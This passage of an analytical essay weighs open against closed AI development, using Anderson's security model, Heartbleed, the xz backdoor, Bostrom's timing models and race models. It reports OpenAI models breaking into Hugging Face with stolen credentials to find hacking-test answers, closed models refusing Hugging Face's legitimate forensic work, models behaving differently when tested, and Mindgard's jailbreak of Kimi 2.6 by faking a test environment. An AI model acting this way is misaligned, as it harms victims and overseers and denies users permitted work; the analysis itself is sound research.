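For example, let K be 1 and λ be 5, the top of the range that Anderson quotes for mature software in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005). Testers spend 10,000 hours on the program and fix whatever they find.

| Testers have the source | Attackers have the source | Testing is worth | Attackers' average time to find a flaw |
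|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| No | No | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Yes | No | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| No | Yes | 2,000 hours | 2,000 hours |

An open program and a closed one are equally secure if testers and attackers have the same access to the source code. A company would prefer that only its own staff could read the source. Anderson thought that for a popular product this advantage soon disappears, because outside customers do far more testing than the staff. Suppose an hour of testing with the source is worth five without it, and the staff test for 10,000 hours with the source before outsiders test for a million hours without it. Together this testing is worth 210,000 hours with the source, so attackers who lack the source need 1.05 million hours to find a flaw. If everyone had had the source from the start, attackers would have needed 1.01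 million hours, so secrecy adds only 4%. But if the source leaks, they need only 210,000 hours, about a fifth of what the open product would have required.

### What upsets the balance

Anderson assumed that software has many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each bug as soon as it is found. He did not think real software met these assumptions. He used the result to direct attention to the ways real software differs from them, because any advantage of open or closed code has to come from one of those differences.

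Testing is boring, and volunteers mostly want to fix the failures that irritate them, so a hostile government might study an obscure piece of code much more closely than any volunteer would. Very rare bugs also favour the attacker. In Anderson's example, a program has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one of them and will find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who searches for a million hours has a 0.1% chance of having found the same bug.

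Openness may improve the code because programmers take more care when they expect others to read their work. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users and, by the formula, should have been that much more reliable. He inferred that Linux made up the difference with better code or more effective testing. The comparison is rough because the number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look for them.

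Obscurity can also let faults build up unnoticed. Banks had used specialised processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few people outside the industry had taken much notice of them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Someone must also be willing to fix the faults that outsiders report. By one account that Anderson cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson's team once gave a manufacturer nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the manufacturer spent that time arguing about which department was to blame. Users of an open program can write the fix themselves without waiting for the manufacturer.

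Finally, users have to install the fix. Announcing a repair reveals to attackers where the hole was, so anyone who delays is in more danger than before. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded that if flaws are numerous and independent, finding and fixing them may do more harm than good. In that case, patched copies are hardly any safer because many other flaws remain, while unpatched copies become very easy to attack.

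### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is an open-source library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. On 31 December 2011 its developers added Heartbeat, a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The new code didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the word and whatever followed it in the server's memory, which might include passwords and encryption keys.

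One of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed the change that introduced the Heartbleed bug and missed the fault. OpenSSL released the faulty code on 14 March 2012, and nobody reported the fault for two years. Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found it on 21 March 2014. Codenomicon, a security firm, found it independently on 2 April, and OpenSSL announced it and released a fix on 7 April. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues give these dates in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014).

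Heartbleed was a simple bug in public code on which a large part of the internet depended. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that it affected between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. If faults were found quickly just because many people could read the code, somebody should have reported it in 2012. But the bug caused no crashes, so nobody had a reason to complain, and the people who eventually found it were paid specialists. Since those specialists were outsiders, Heartbleed is evidence against the claim that a crowd finds faults quickly, but not against the value of outside scrutiny.

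It is also odd that two searchers found the bug within twelve days of each other after it had gone unreported for two years. Something may have drawn specialists to OpenSSL that spring, and if so, it could have drawn attackers too. Durumeric and colleagues searched recorded traffic from four sites and found no attacks before the announcement. This makes widespread earlier attacks unlikely but doesn't rule out a few careful ones elsewhere.

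The attacks, which came from almost 700 sources, began less than 24 hours after the announcement. By then all but five of the 100 most popular sites had installed the fix. Smaller sites were slower, and after two days 11% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Almost two months later, 3% still were. Installing the fix was not always enough, because an attacker might already have copied a site's private key. Of the sites still vulnerable after 48 hours, only 10% replaced their security certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key. Part of the delay was due to ignorance, since patching rose by 47% when Durumeric and colleagues wrote to the operators of vulnerable servers.

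### The xz backdoor

The second case was sabotage. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) warned a security mailing list on 29 March 2024 that someone had planted a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in two releases of xz, an open-source compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. The backdoor interfered with ssh, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers, and probably let the attacker take control of those computers.

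Andres Freund found the xz backdoor by investigating odd symptoms, not by reading xz's code. He noticed that ssh logins on some of his machines were using a lot of processing time, and measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without. He also saw unexplained errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced these symptoms to xz and at first assumed that only one Linux distribution's copy was at fault.

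The saboteur expected people to read the code and hid the attack from them. Most of the malicious code was scrambled inside files that looked like test data, and a line needed to activate it appeared only in the packaged releases, not in the public source repository. A volunteer who read every line of code in the repository would have missed the attack. Freund thought the project member who had added the files was probably responsible, since that person had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes for the errors the backdoor was causing.

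Openness helped both the saboteur and Freund. The saboteur could join because the project accepted help from strangers. A company can also hire a saboteur, but it has more opportunity to check who its programmers are. Freund, who was not a security researcher, could compare the packaged release with the repository, work out roughly what the hidden code did, and publish his analysis straight away. With a closed product, he could have done little more than report the slow login and wait for an answer.

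He also found the backdoor in time, because most Linux distributions had adopted the affected releases only in test versions, if at all. If it had run half a second faster, he might have had no reason to investigate. The crowd is good at noticing faults that cause visible trouble, but somebody has to pay specialists to search for silent ones like Heartbleed.

### What changes when the system is an AI model

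Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, or point to the line that makes the model deceive its users. So the part of Raymond's argument that depends on people reading the code does not apply to published weights.

Outside researchers can still learn a lot from the weights. They can run the model as often as their hardware allows, observe its internal activity, and retrain it to see what it becomes capable of. Anthropic's team could make its stripped version of GLM-5.3 only because Z.ai had published the weights. Access to the weights presumably makes faults easier to find by some factor λ, but nobody has measured λ, and the factor of 3 to 5 that Anderson quotes for source code can't be used to estimate it.

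Finding a fault in a model also doesn't lead to a repair as directly as it does in software. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes how Mindgard, an AI security company, spent a week getting Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to abandon its restrictions. Mindgard interfered with the model's standing instructions and got it to respond as if it were in a secure test environment. Kimi then produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply by the time CBS News published the story.

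Corrupted copies are a more serious departure from Anderson's model than slow patching. In his model, attackers break into a program that someone else runs, and that person wants the fix. The site owners who ignored Heartbleed were negligent or hadn't heard of it. But a corrupted copy belongs to the attacker, who doesn't want to repair it. Openness still makes the attacker's work easier, and the defenders' repairs no longer cancel that advantage. Anderson's balance could still hold for the honest users of an open model, who want their copies to resist tricks and behave well.

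Outside reviewers of a self-improving AI create another risk that OpenSSL's readers did not. OpenSSL's readers could use its code to harm the world only by finding a flaw, but a reviewer who has the AI's complete code can switch it on. Each extra reviewer may therefore add one to N, the number of groups that could cause a disaster.

The most difficult case is a failure that leaves no second attempt. Suppose a team tests its system for t hours, fixes what it finds, and then leaves the system unchanged. With K equal to 1, the failure rate stays at 1/t, and the chance of at least one failure in h hours of use is

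1 − e^(−h/t)

After 10,000 hours of testing, there is a 63% chance of a failure in the next 10,000 hours. Developers of ordinary software can accept that risk because they can repair the fault and carry on. If the first failure could kill everyone, developers must do all the testing before they run the system. Reducing the chance of failure to 1% would take about a million hours of testing, a hundred times as long as the system will run.

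One tester would need 114 years to do this, but a thousand testers working around the clock could finish in six weeks. That speed would strongly favor publishing only if the testers were harmless. By the earlier formula, a thousand holders who each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster raise the risk of one before the launch to 63%, which defeats the purpose of the testing. The team would do better to run a thousand copies on its own machines, with safeguards against escape, or to let selected outsiders use the system under supervision without giving them the weights.

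The team can run tests for many hours on its own machines, but it can't reproduce the variety of outside use. Anderson points out that a program may seem very reliable after long testing by one person and then show several bugs as soon as a second person tries it. A few dozen outsiders with different habits may therefore find more faults than another million hours of the same tests. The formula also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test. If such a model has faults that appear only outside tests, no amount of testing will reveal them.

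### Help with safety and help with capability

Outsiders who can find a model's faults can often also make it more capable, so it matters which kind of help a project invites. Bostrom favours partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals, and he considers openness about safety measures plausibly good for both present and future generations. He is warier of publishing source code and scientific results, which could make the race between projects so close that a project could win only by forgoing any safety method that causes delay or limits performance.

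Economic incentives are another reason to expect outsiders to add more to safety than to capability. Bostrom discusses the old observation that a firm cannot capture the full value of basic ideas that others are free to use. A company can sell a more capable model, so it already has a strong incentive to hire people to build one. If it finds a better way to prevent disasters, most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Companies are therefore likely to leave more questions unstudied in safety than in capability, and academics or volunteers can study them without needing a product to sell. How much they can do depends on what the project shares with them, but many safety questions can be studied without making the weights public.

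### Open weights in an emergency

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had an urgent use for model weights it could run itself. The models had got in through a malicious dataset, stolen credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains how staff reconstructed the attack. They wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

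The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack log with closed models, which Fortune (2026) reports were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. None of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials had to leave the company.

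OpenAI later explained that its models had been taking a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Keeping the models' weights private had therefore not prevented a serious attack, and a model with public weights helped Hugging Face deal with it. OpenAI, which mainly sells closed models, confirms that Hugging Face had begun its reconstruction with open models before the two companies were in contact.

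The case is good evidence that defenders need models that will work for them in an emergency, but it doesn't show outsiders finding a fault in a published model. Anthropic might have removed the obstacle by approving Hugging Face as a defender in advance, though the sensitive data would still have gone to another company. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised having a capable model tested and ready on one's own machines before an incident.

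### The open-weights letter

The argument about scrutiny became part of a lobbying campaign on 24 July, eight days after the disclosure, when a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft called on American policymakers to promote open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that the coalition presented these models as key to keeping the country's technological lead. The letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, initially had 25 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August, including OpenAI, which had signed late.

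In the August version, published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories apply Raymond's argument to models almost unchanged. They say a broad community can examine how open models behave, find vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve them over time. They add that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure, and they cite open-source software as proof that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity". The xz case showed that it can be, but Freund had a source repository to compare with the release, and the people running the backdoored copies wanted to remove them.

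Most of the original signatories stand to gain from open weights:

- Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware on which people run downloaded models. Microsoft rents out computing power for the same purpose.
- Meta, Mistral, IBM, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection have published weights or built their plans around doing so. Hugging Face hosts them.
- Perplexity, Replit, Box and ServiceNow build products on top of AI models and benefit when there are cheap ones to choose from. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in companies that do the same.
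- CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, and its analysts could run into the same refusals as Hugging Face's.
- The Linux Foundation and Mozilla are non-profit organisations with a long-standing commitment to open source.

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the companies' support was genuine. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain as a way to increase sales, because open models compete with its main products, although OpenAI has released some open models itself.

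Anthropic, which has the opposite commercial interest, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply within days, according to CBS News. On the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, he wrote that it seemed "at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true".

Measurements could narrow this disagreement. In 2002 Anderson wished for a study of a program that had split into open and closed versions, to compare how fast each became more reliable. Several AI developers now offer the same model both as a download and as a hosted service. Researchers could track how many faults outsiders find in each, how long repairs take, and how many downloaded copies receive them.

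## What waiting costs

Outsiders who find faults may also save a project time, so a team that works in secret may finish later than it would have in the open. If it does, people wait longer for the benefits, which might be anything from better software to cures for diseases, and some die waiting. A catastrophe that the finished AI could have prevented, such as an engineered pandemic, may also happen during the delay.

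Finishing a powerful AI system a year later normally delays all its benefits by a year, including new medicines that would take years to get through trials and into hospitals. If the system would eventually prevent ten million deaths a year, a year's delay would lead to about ten million more deaths over time, even if the system would have saved only a few thousand people in its first year.

### Does secrecy slow a project down?

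In 2017, Bostrom found arguments for and against sharing work openly. When developers share their work, researchers in different organisations don't have to repeat it, and nobody has to negotiate to use a patented idea. Anyone can also use a published program at almost no extra cost. But a firm has less reason to pay for discoveries that its competitors can copy. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter therefore see some value in monopoly profits, because they help pay for new products even though they make current ones more expensive.

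Some incentives would remain under openness. Copying takes time, so the originator gets a head start. A company can give away its software and sell something that goes with it, as Nvidia does with chips. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so an open laboratory may find it easier to hire good ones. Bostrom concluded that the overall effect of a general rule in favour of openness was unclear. If such a rule slowed progress slightly, people might be better off because existing technology would be cheaper and more widely available, but the loss from a large slowdown would probably outweigh that gain.

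The case for openness is stronger when a single project decides for itself. A general rule of openness reduces every developer's expected profits, whereas a single project that publishes gives up mainly its own, and everyone else can use its work. Bostrom thought a charitable funder would plausibly speed progress more by supporting open science, at least in theoretical research. But he also cited a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free innovations can crowd out so much commercial innovation that growth falls.

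Bostrom also assumed that the money a project loses by publishing would otherwise have been spent on something that doesn't affect technical progress. That is doubtful for a company that spends its revenue on training the next model. In 2000, Yudkowsky could hope that a thousand volunteers would outdo ten paid programmers, but volunteers can't supply thousands of chips. The more a project depends on expensive hardware, the more likely secrecy is to speed it up by attracting investors.

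Bostrom expected a marginal increase in openness to have only a modest effect on speed. If it would shorten a five-year project by 10%, secrecy would add six months, and that is the delay to weigh against the risk of corrupted copies.

Saving those six months also has a drawback. Bostrom pointed out that developers are likely to share safety research fairly freely anyway, so further openness would speed up other AI research more than safety research. The system might then arrive before anyone knew how to control it.

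### How many people die in a year

Bostrom wrote in 2017 that almost 1% of people were dying each year. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, might greatly reduce deaths or improve people's lives. If it did, and if existing people matter most, even a small change in its arrival date could be important.

"Almost 1%" is a little high for the share of people who now die each year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.76% of a population of about 8.2 billion. By Yudkowsky's count, about 0.9% of people died in 2000, so "almost 1%" fits that year better.

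At the current rate, 31 million people would die during a six-month delay. The delay would be to blame only for the deaths that the AI would have prevented, and that number depends on whether the project succeeds. If it had an even chance of preventing half of all deaths, the expected number of deaths due to the delay would be about 8 million.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Someone who counts future generations equally will weigh delay very differently. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with a calculation that seems to favour haste. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilisation could support 10^10 people around each star, its population would be 10^23. If each life lasts about a century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10^13 possible lives.

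But the civilisation might never get there at all. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas our actions could realistically delay settlement only by years or decades. Suppose the future would be equally valuable in each of L years, p is the existential risk, and settlement starts T years late. The expected value is then proportional to

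(1 − p) × (L − T)

Lowering p by one percentage point adds about 0.01 × L, while a delay of T years loses at most T. If L is one billion years, that reduction in risk is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom gives the figure as "over 10 million years". By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by one part in a hundred million.

The exact length of the future hardly matters. If humanity could expect only another 100,000 years, one percentage point would still be worth a thousand years of waiting. How much the future counts matters more. Bostrom thought the argument could hold with some discounting of future benefits, but if each year counts 3% less than the one before, a percentage point is worth only about four months of waiting. He also assumed that future lives would be worth living and that it is better for more such people to exist, which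 some philosophers deny.

In the same paper, Bostrom considered people who care only about those who are alive now or will exist whatever we do. People with this view would have to balance safety against speed, because anyone who dies of old age before other galaxies are settled would not benefit from the settlement.

### The rule for other catastrophes

If future generations count equally, the deaths and postponed benefits are tiny compared with the value of a very long future. The third harm of delay, the risk of a catastrophe from another source, still matters because such a catastrophe would destroy that future.

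Let h be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe that the finished AI would prevent, excluding any caused by the project itself. Over T years, the chance of such a catastrophe is about hT, as long as hT is small. A delay of T years is therefore worth accepting on risk grounds if it cuts the project's own risk by more than about hT.

Suppose a team estimates its own existential risk at 5% if it publishes as it works and 3% if it works in secret, but secrecy would take three years longer. If h is 0.2% a year, hT is 0.6 percentage points. Secrecy lowers the project's risk by 2 points, so it is worth the delay. The chances of avoiding catastrophe are:

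- With publication, 1 − 0.05 = 95.0%.
- With secrecy, 0.998^3 × 0.97 = 96.4%.

If h were 1%, the chance with secrecy would fall to 94.1%, and the team should publish. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable value for h. Yudkowsky gave even odds that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. If its arrival meant extinction, those odds would have implied an h of about 7% a year.

The choice also depends on whose lives count. Suppose the AI, if safe, would prevent almost all deaths, and the team cares only about people alive today. In each year of waiting, 0.76% of those people die ordinary deaths, and there is also the 0.2% risk of catastrophe. Over three years these add up to about 2.9 percentage points, more than the 2 points that secrecy saves, so the same team with the same estimates should now publish.

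*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs background risk against the one-off risk of launching an AGI in much the same way. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, presumably because they may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch. Binder's uncomfortable conclusion is that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because a technique that makes a launch a little safer could persuade a selfish developer to go ahead. This is a reason for some caution about Bostrom's view that openness about safety measures is plausibly good for everyone.

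Waiting also leaves people exposed to the AI systems that already exist. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of moving to a more capable system from the danger of remaining at the present level. A pause stops only the first. Waiting another month is worthwhile if that month's safety research removes more danger from later development than the month itself adds. The simplest version of this calculation assumes that the laboratory later resumes the path it would have followed, but the laboratory would probably have more computing power after the pause and might move faster.

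### Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing

In 2026, Bostrom returned to the question he had left open for people who care about those alive today. He compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient will certainly die without it, and waiting for a better surgeon is also risky.

He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

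(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the present 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

When waiting is possible, safety work can lower the risk before launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following best waiting times for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. Progress of 10% a year means safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

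| Safety progress per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

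The longest waits occur when the risk is high and safety work progresses fairly slowly. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small enough to accept, and if there is no progress, waiting does not reduce the risk.

However, the model overstates the deaths during a short wait. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. Most people die in old age, so only 0.76% will die in the next year. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch. That loss is also about 2 points, so the best wait is only eight months. With the real death rate, the loss is 0.6 points, and the same method gives a wait of about 11 years, or slightly less because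 the people now alive would be getting older. The 97% limit doesn't change, because it uses only life expectancy.

For a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, Bostrom also calculates that discounting future years at 3% lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people also value each extra year less as their lives get longer, it rises to 8.4 years. Launching after that wait still carries a risk of more than 20%.

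The most useful version of Bostrom's model separates the time it takes to build an AGI from a pause between finishing and deploying it. He expects safety work to go unusually well at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is then 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%. If the developers can also choose how fast to build the system, it is often best to build it quickly and then pause before deploying it.

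Testing during a pause could work better than fixing its length in advance, because a team that learns whether its system is dangerous can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. Bostrom notes that this helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

He does not present the calculations as policy advice. The best launch date is earlier for the old and the sick than for the young and healthy, and nobody controls the date for everyone. A badly organised pause could move the work to less careful developers, or let hardware accumulate, making progress abrupt once the pause ends. His confidence varies between versions of the paper. In the version on his website, he calls it "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls it only "plausible". The weaker word is easier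 to defend because the claim depends on success bringing a very large extension of life.

### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and considers mainly how long and how well they live. Häggström also cares about future generations, which Bostrom's calculation leaves out. He doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks for the chance of living to 1,000. He thinks a developer should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching a superintelligence, a condition that Bostrom does not discuss.

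The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, saying that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He expected readers to quote the paper as a general argument for speed despite its disclaimers. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's ethical view all things considered, but that it was worth working out because it could be part of a more plausible view. He also thinks that people's concern for their parents, who need an earlier launch, roughly cancels out their concern for their children, who can wait longer.

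That answer works for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't address a wish for humanity to continue, which counts against any gamble with extinction. Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, any generation with 40 years left should have accepted a 95% risk of extinction in return for a 5% chance of living 1,400 years. If one of them had taken that gamble and lost, nobody would be alive now.

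How much people actually care about the distant future is less certain. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on protecting future ones. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Neither point shows that people are indifferent to extinction. The 2026 paper is best read as an account of what people alive today lose from delay, and a decision about publishing also has to give some weight to everyone who might live later.

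Häggström's demand for consent applies to waiting as well as publishing, so it does not automatically favour secrecy or delay. A team that publishes a dangerous system exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to, but a team that waits also decides for dying people who might have preferred to take the chance.

### Delaying development and delaying publication

Bostrom's 2017 discussion of speed was about developers who share their code and ideas while they work. Publishing a finished system's weights cannot make that system arrive sooner, although it may help other developers build the next one. A team that keeps the weights private can still let people use the system. If a hosted AI designs a cure for Alzheimer's disease, patients can have the cure even if no one can download the AI.

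Withholding a finished system deprives people only of the benefit they cannot get through the developer's service. They may be unable to afford the service, or may have data they can't send to another company. The developer's safeguards may also block legitimate work, as happened to Hugging Face during its emergency. If the service provides 90% of the benefit that publication would, withholding the weights for a year loses as much benefit as delaying the whole system by about five weeks.

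If the team neither publishes the system nor runs it for anyone, all of its benefits are delayed. This is the final pause in Bostrom's model. If the system could prevent most deaths, a two-week pause would mean losing most of the 2.4 million people who die worldwide in that time. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 did far less harm, because that model would have prevented hardly any of those deaths and defenders already had GLM-5.2.

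A team could publish its research during development to save time, while keeping the finished weights private. But the research would also help competitors that have their own chips, and one of them might finish while the team was paused to test its system.

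## How competing developers change the choice

A team can safely pause to test its system only if nobody else is about to launch a similar one. Publishing the team's methods brings competitors closer to launching, because they no longer have to discover those methods themselves. Secrecy may preserve the time for testing, but it may also leave one company or government in control of the system.

### The careless developer finishes first

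In December 2015 OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory that promised to make its work available to everyone. Within a week the psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He described a race between two developers. Dr Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and he will test his own until he is confident in it. Dr Amoral just wants to finish first. If they know the same methods, Dr Amoral wins because he skips the testing.

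Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr Good, which might put him far enough ahead to finish first anyway. But if Dr Good publishes his discoveries while still testing, Dr Amoral can download them and switch the system on.

The argument depends on whether Dr Good's lead is longer than the time his safety work takes. Suppose the safety work takes 12 months, the two men otherwise build at the same speed, and Dr Amoral would need 18 months to repeat Dr Good's discoveries. Dr Good then launches six months before Dr Amoral if he keeps the discoveries secret, but a year after him if he publishes them.

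Secrecy doesn't help Dr Good if Dr Amoral is already ahead, and it helps the world only if the team keeping the secret is careful. Bostrom remarks that most groups will probably think they are exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are.

Alexander worried most that AI would be hard to control and would go from feeble to far beyond human ability within weeks or months, a "hard takeoff". In that case, giving everyone a copy would protect nobody, because there would be little time between the first useful AI and one that no human controls. He conceded that OpenAI's approach would make more sense if progress was slow and control was easy, because there would then be many roughly equal AIs and the main question would be who controlled them.

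He supported the idea of a hard takeoff with an analogy from evolution, which he said took twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to reach people with nuclear weapons. The analogy is weak because the people who built nuclear weapons owed much of their advantage to accumulated knowledge rather than better brains.

### Sutskever's email

Two weeks later an unnamed correspondent sent Alexander's post to Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and later chief scientist, replied within the hour, on 2 January 2016. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces his reply in full.

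Sutskever wrote that if there is a hard takeoff and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed in his reply.

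After Musk sued the company, OpenAI (2024) quoted this conclusion and Musk's answer to show that he had never thought its mission required publishing an AGI. The quotation in the main text of its post stops just before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

If a project publishes only its methods, the danger comes only from companies, governments and very rich people, because others can't afford the hardware Sutskever mentions. Hardware is less of a barrier if the project publishes its weights, because users don't have to pay to train the model.

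OpenAI's founders had considered some secrecy before Alexander wrote. In November 2015 Sam Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. A month later he told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asked Sutskever whether safety or money had led OpenAI to close its models. He said the models were not yet capable enough for safety to decide the question and the field was in a competitive phase, though he expected safety to become the obvious reason one day. His email shows that OpenAI's founders took Alexander's argument seriously, but by his own account competition explained more of the company's secrecy in 2023 than safety did.

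### Losing the option to pause

Bostrom's 2017 paper explains more generally how openness makes a race closer. Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.

A close race is especially dangerous if developers can finish their safety work only after building the rest of the system. Bostrom supposes that designing, installing and testing a means of control takes six months after the AI is otherwise fully functional. A developer with an eight-month lead can do this work and still launch first. If openness has cut its lead to two months, it will finish four months behind a rival that skips the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models trail closed ones by roughly four months on average,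 which is less than the six months needed for safety work in Bostrom's example.

A large lead would also let a developer accept a slower but safer system, whereas a developer with no lead would have to launch a faster, unsafe one or lose the race. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If speed were all that mattered, the slow AI would do only as much work in a ten-month lead as the fast one could do in three days. The developer would therefore have to use those ten months to find a way to make the fast AI safe, or to get other developers and governments to agree not to launch it.

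### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this kind of race into a mathematical model:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which chance sets between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI. Precautions therefore make a team slower.
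- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

The size of µ sets how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 2, the largest possible difference in ability counts twice as much as the difference between complete safety and no precautions. The model assumes the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

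Suppose five fully hostile teams are competing, µ equals 2, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they all start with complete safety, each has a one-in-five chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by 1/µ points, or half a point. It also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the one case in five where it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by 0.2 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its precautions, and the others do the same.

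As the teams become less safe, winning is worth less to them, because their own AI is more likely to cause a disaster. They stop when the benefit of another cut equals its cost:

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

Here s is 2/5, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With only two teams, each would win half the time, so a team making the first cut would gain half a point and lose half a point. Neither team would have a reason to make it, and the chance of disaster would be zero.

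For µ equal to 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
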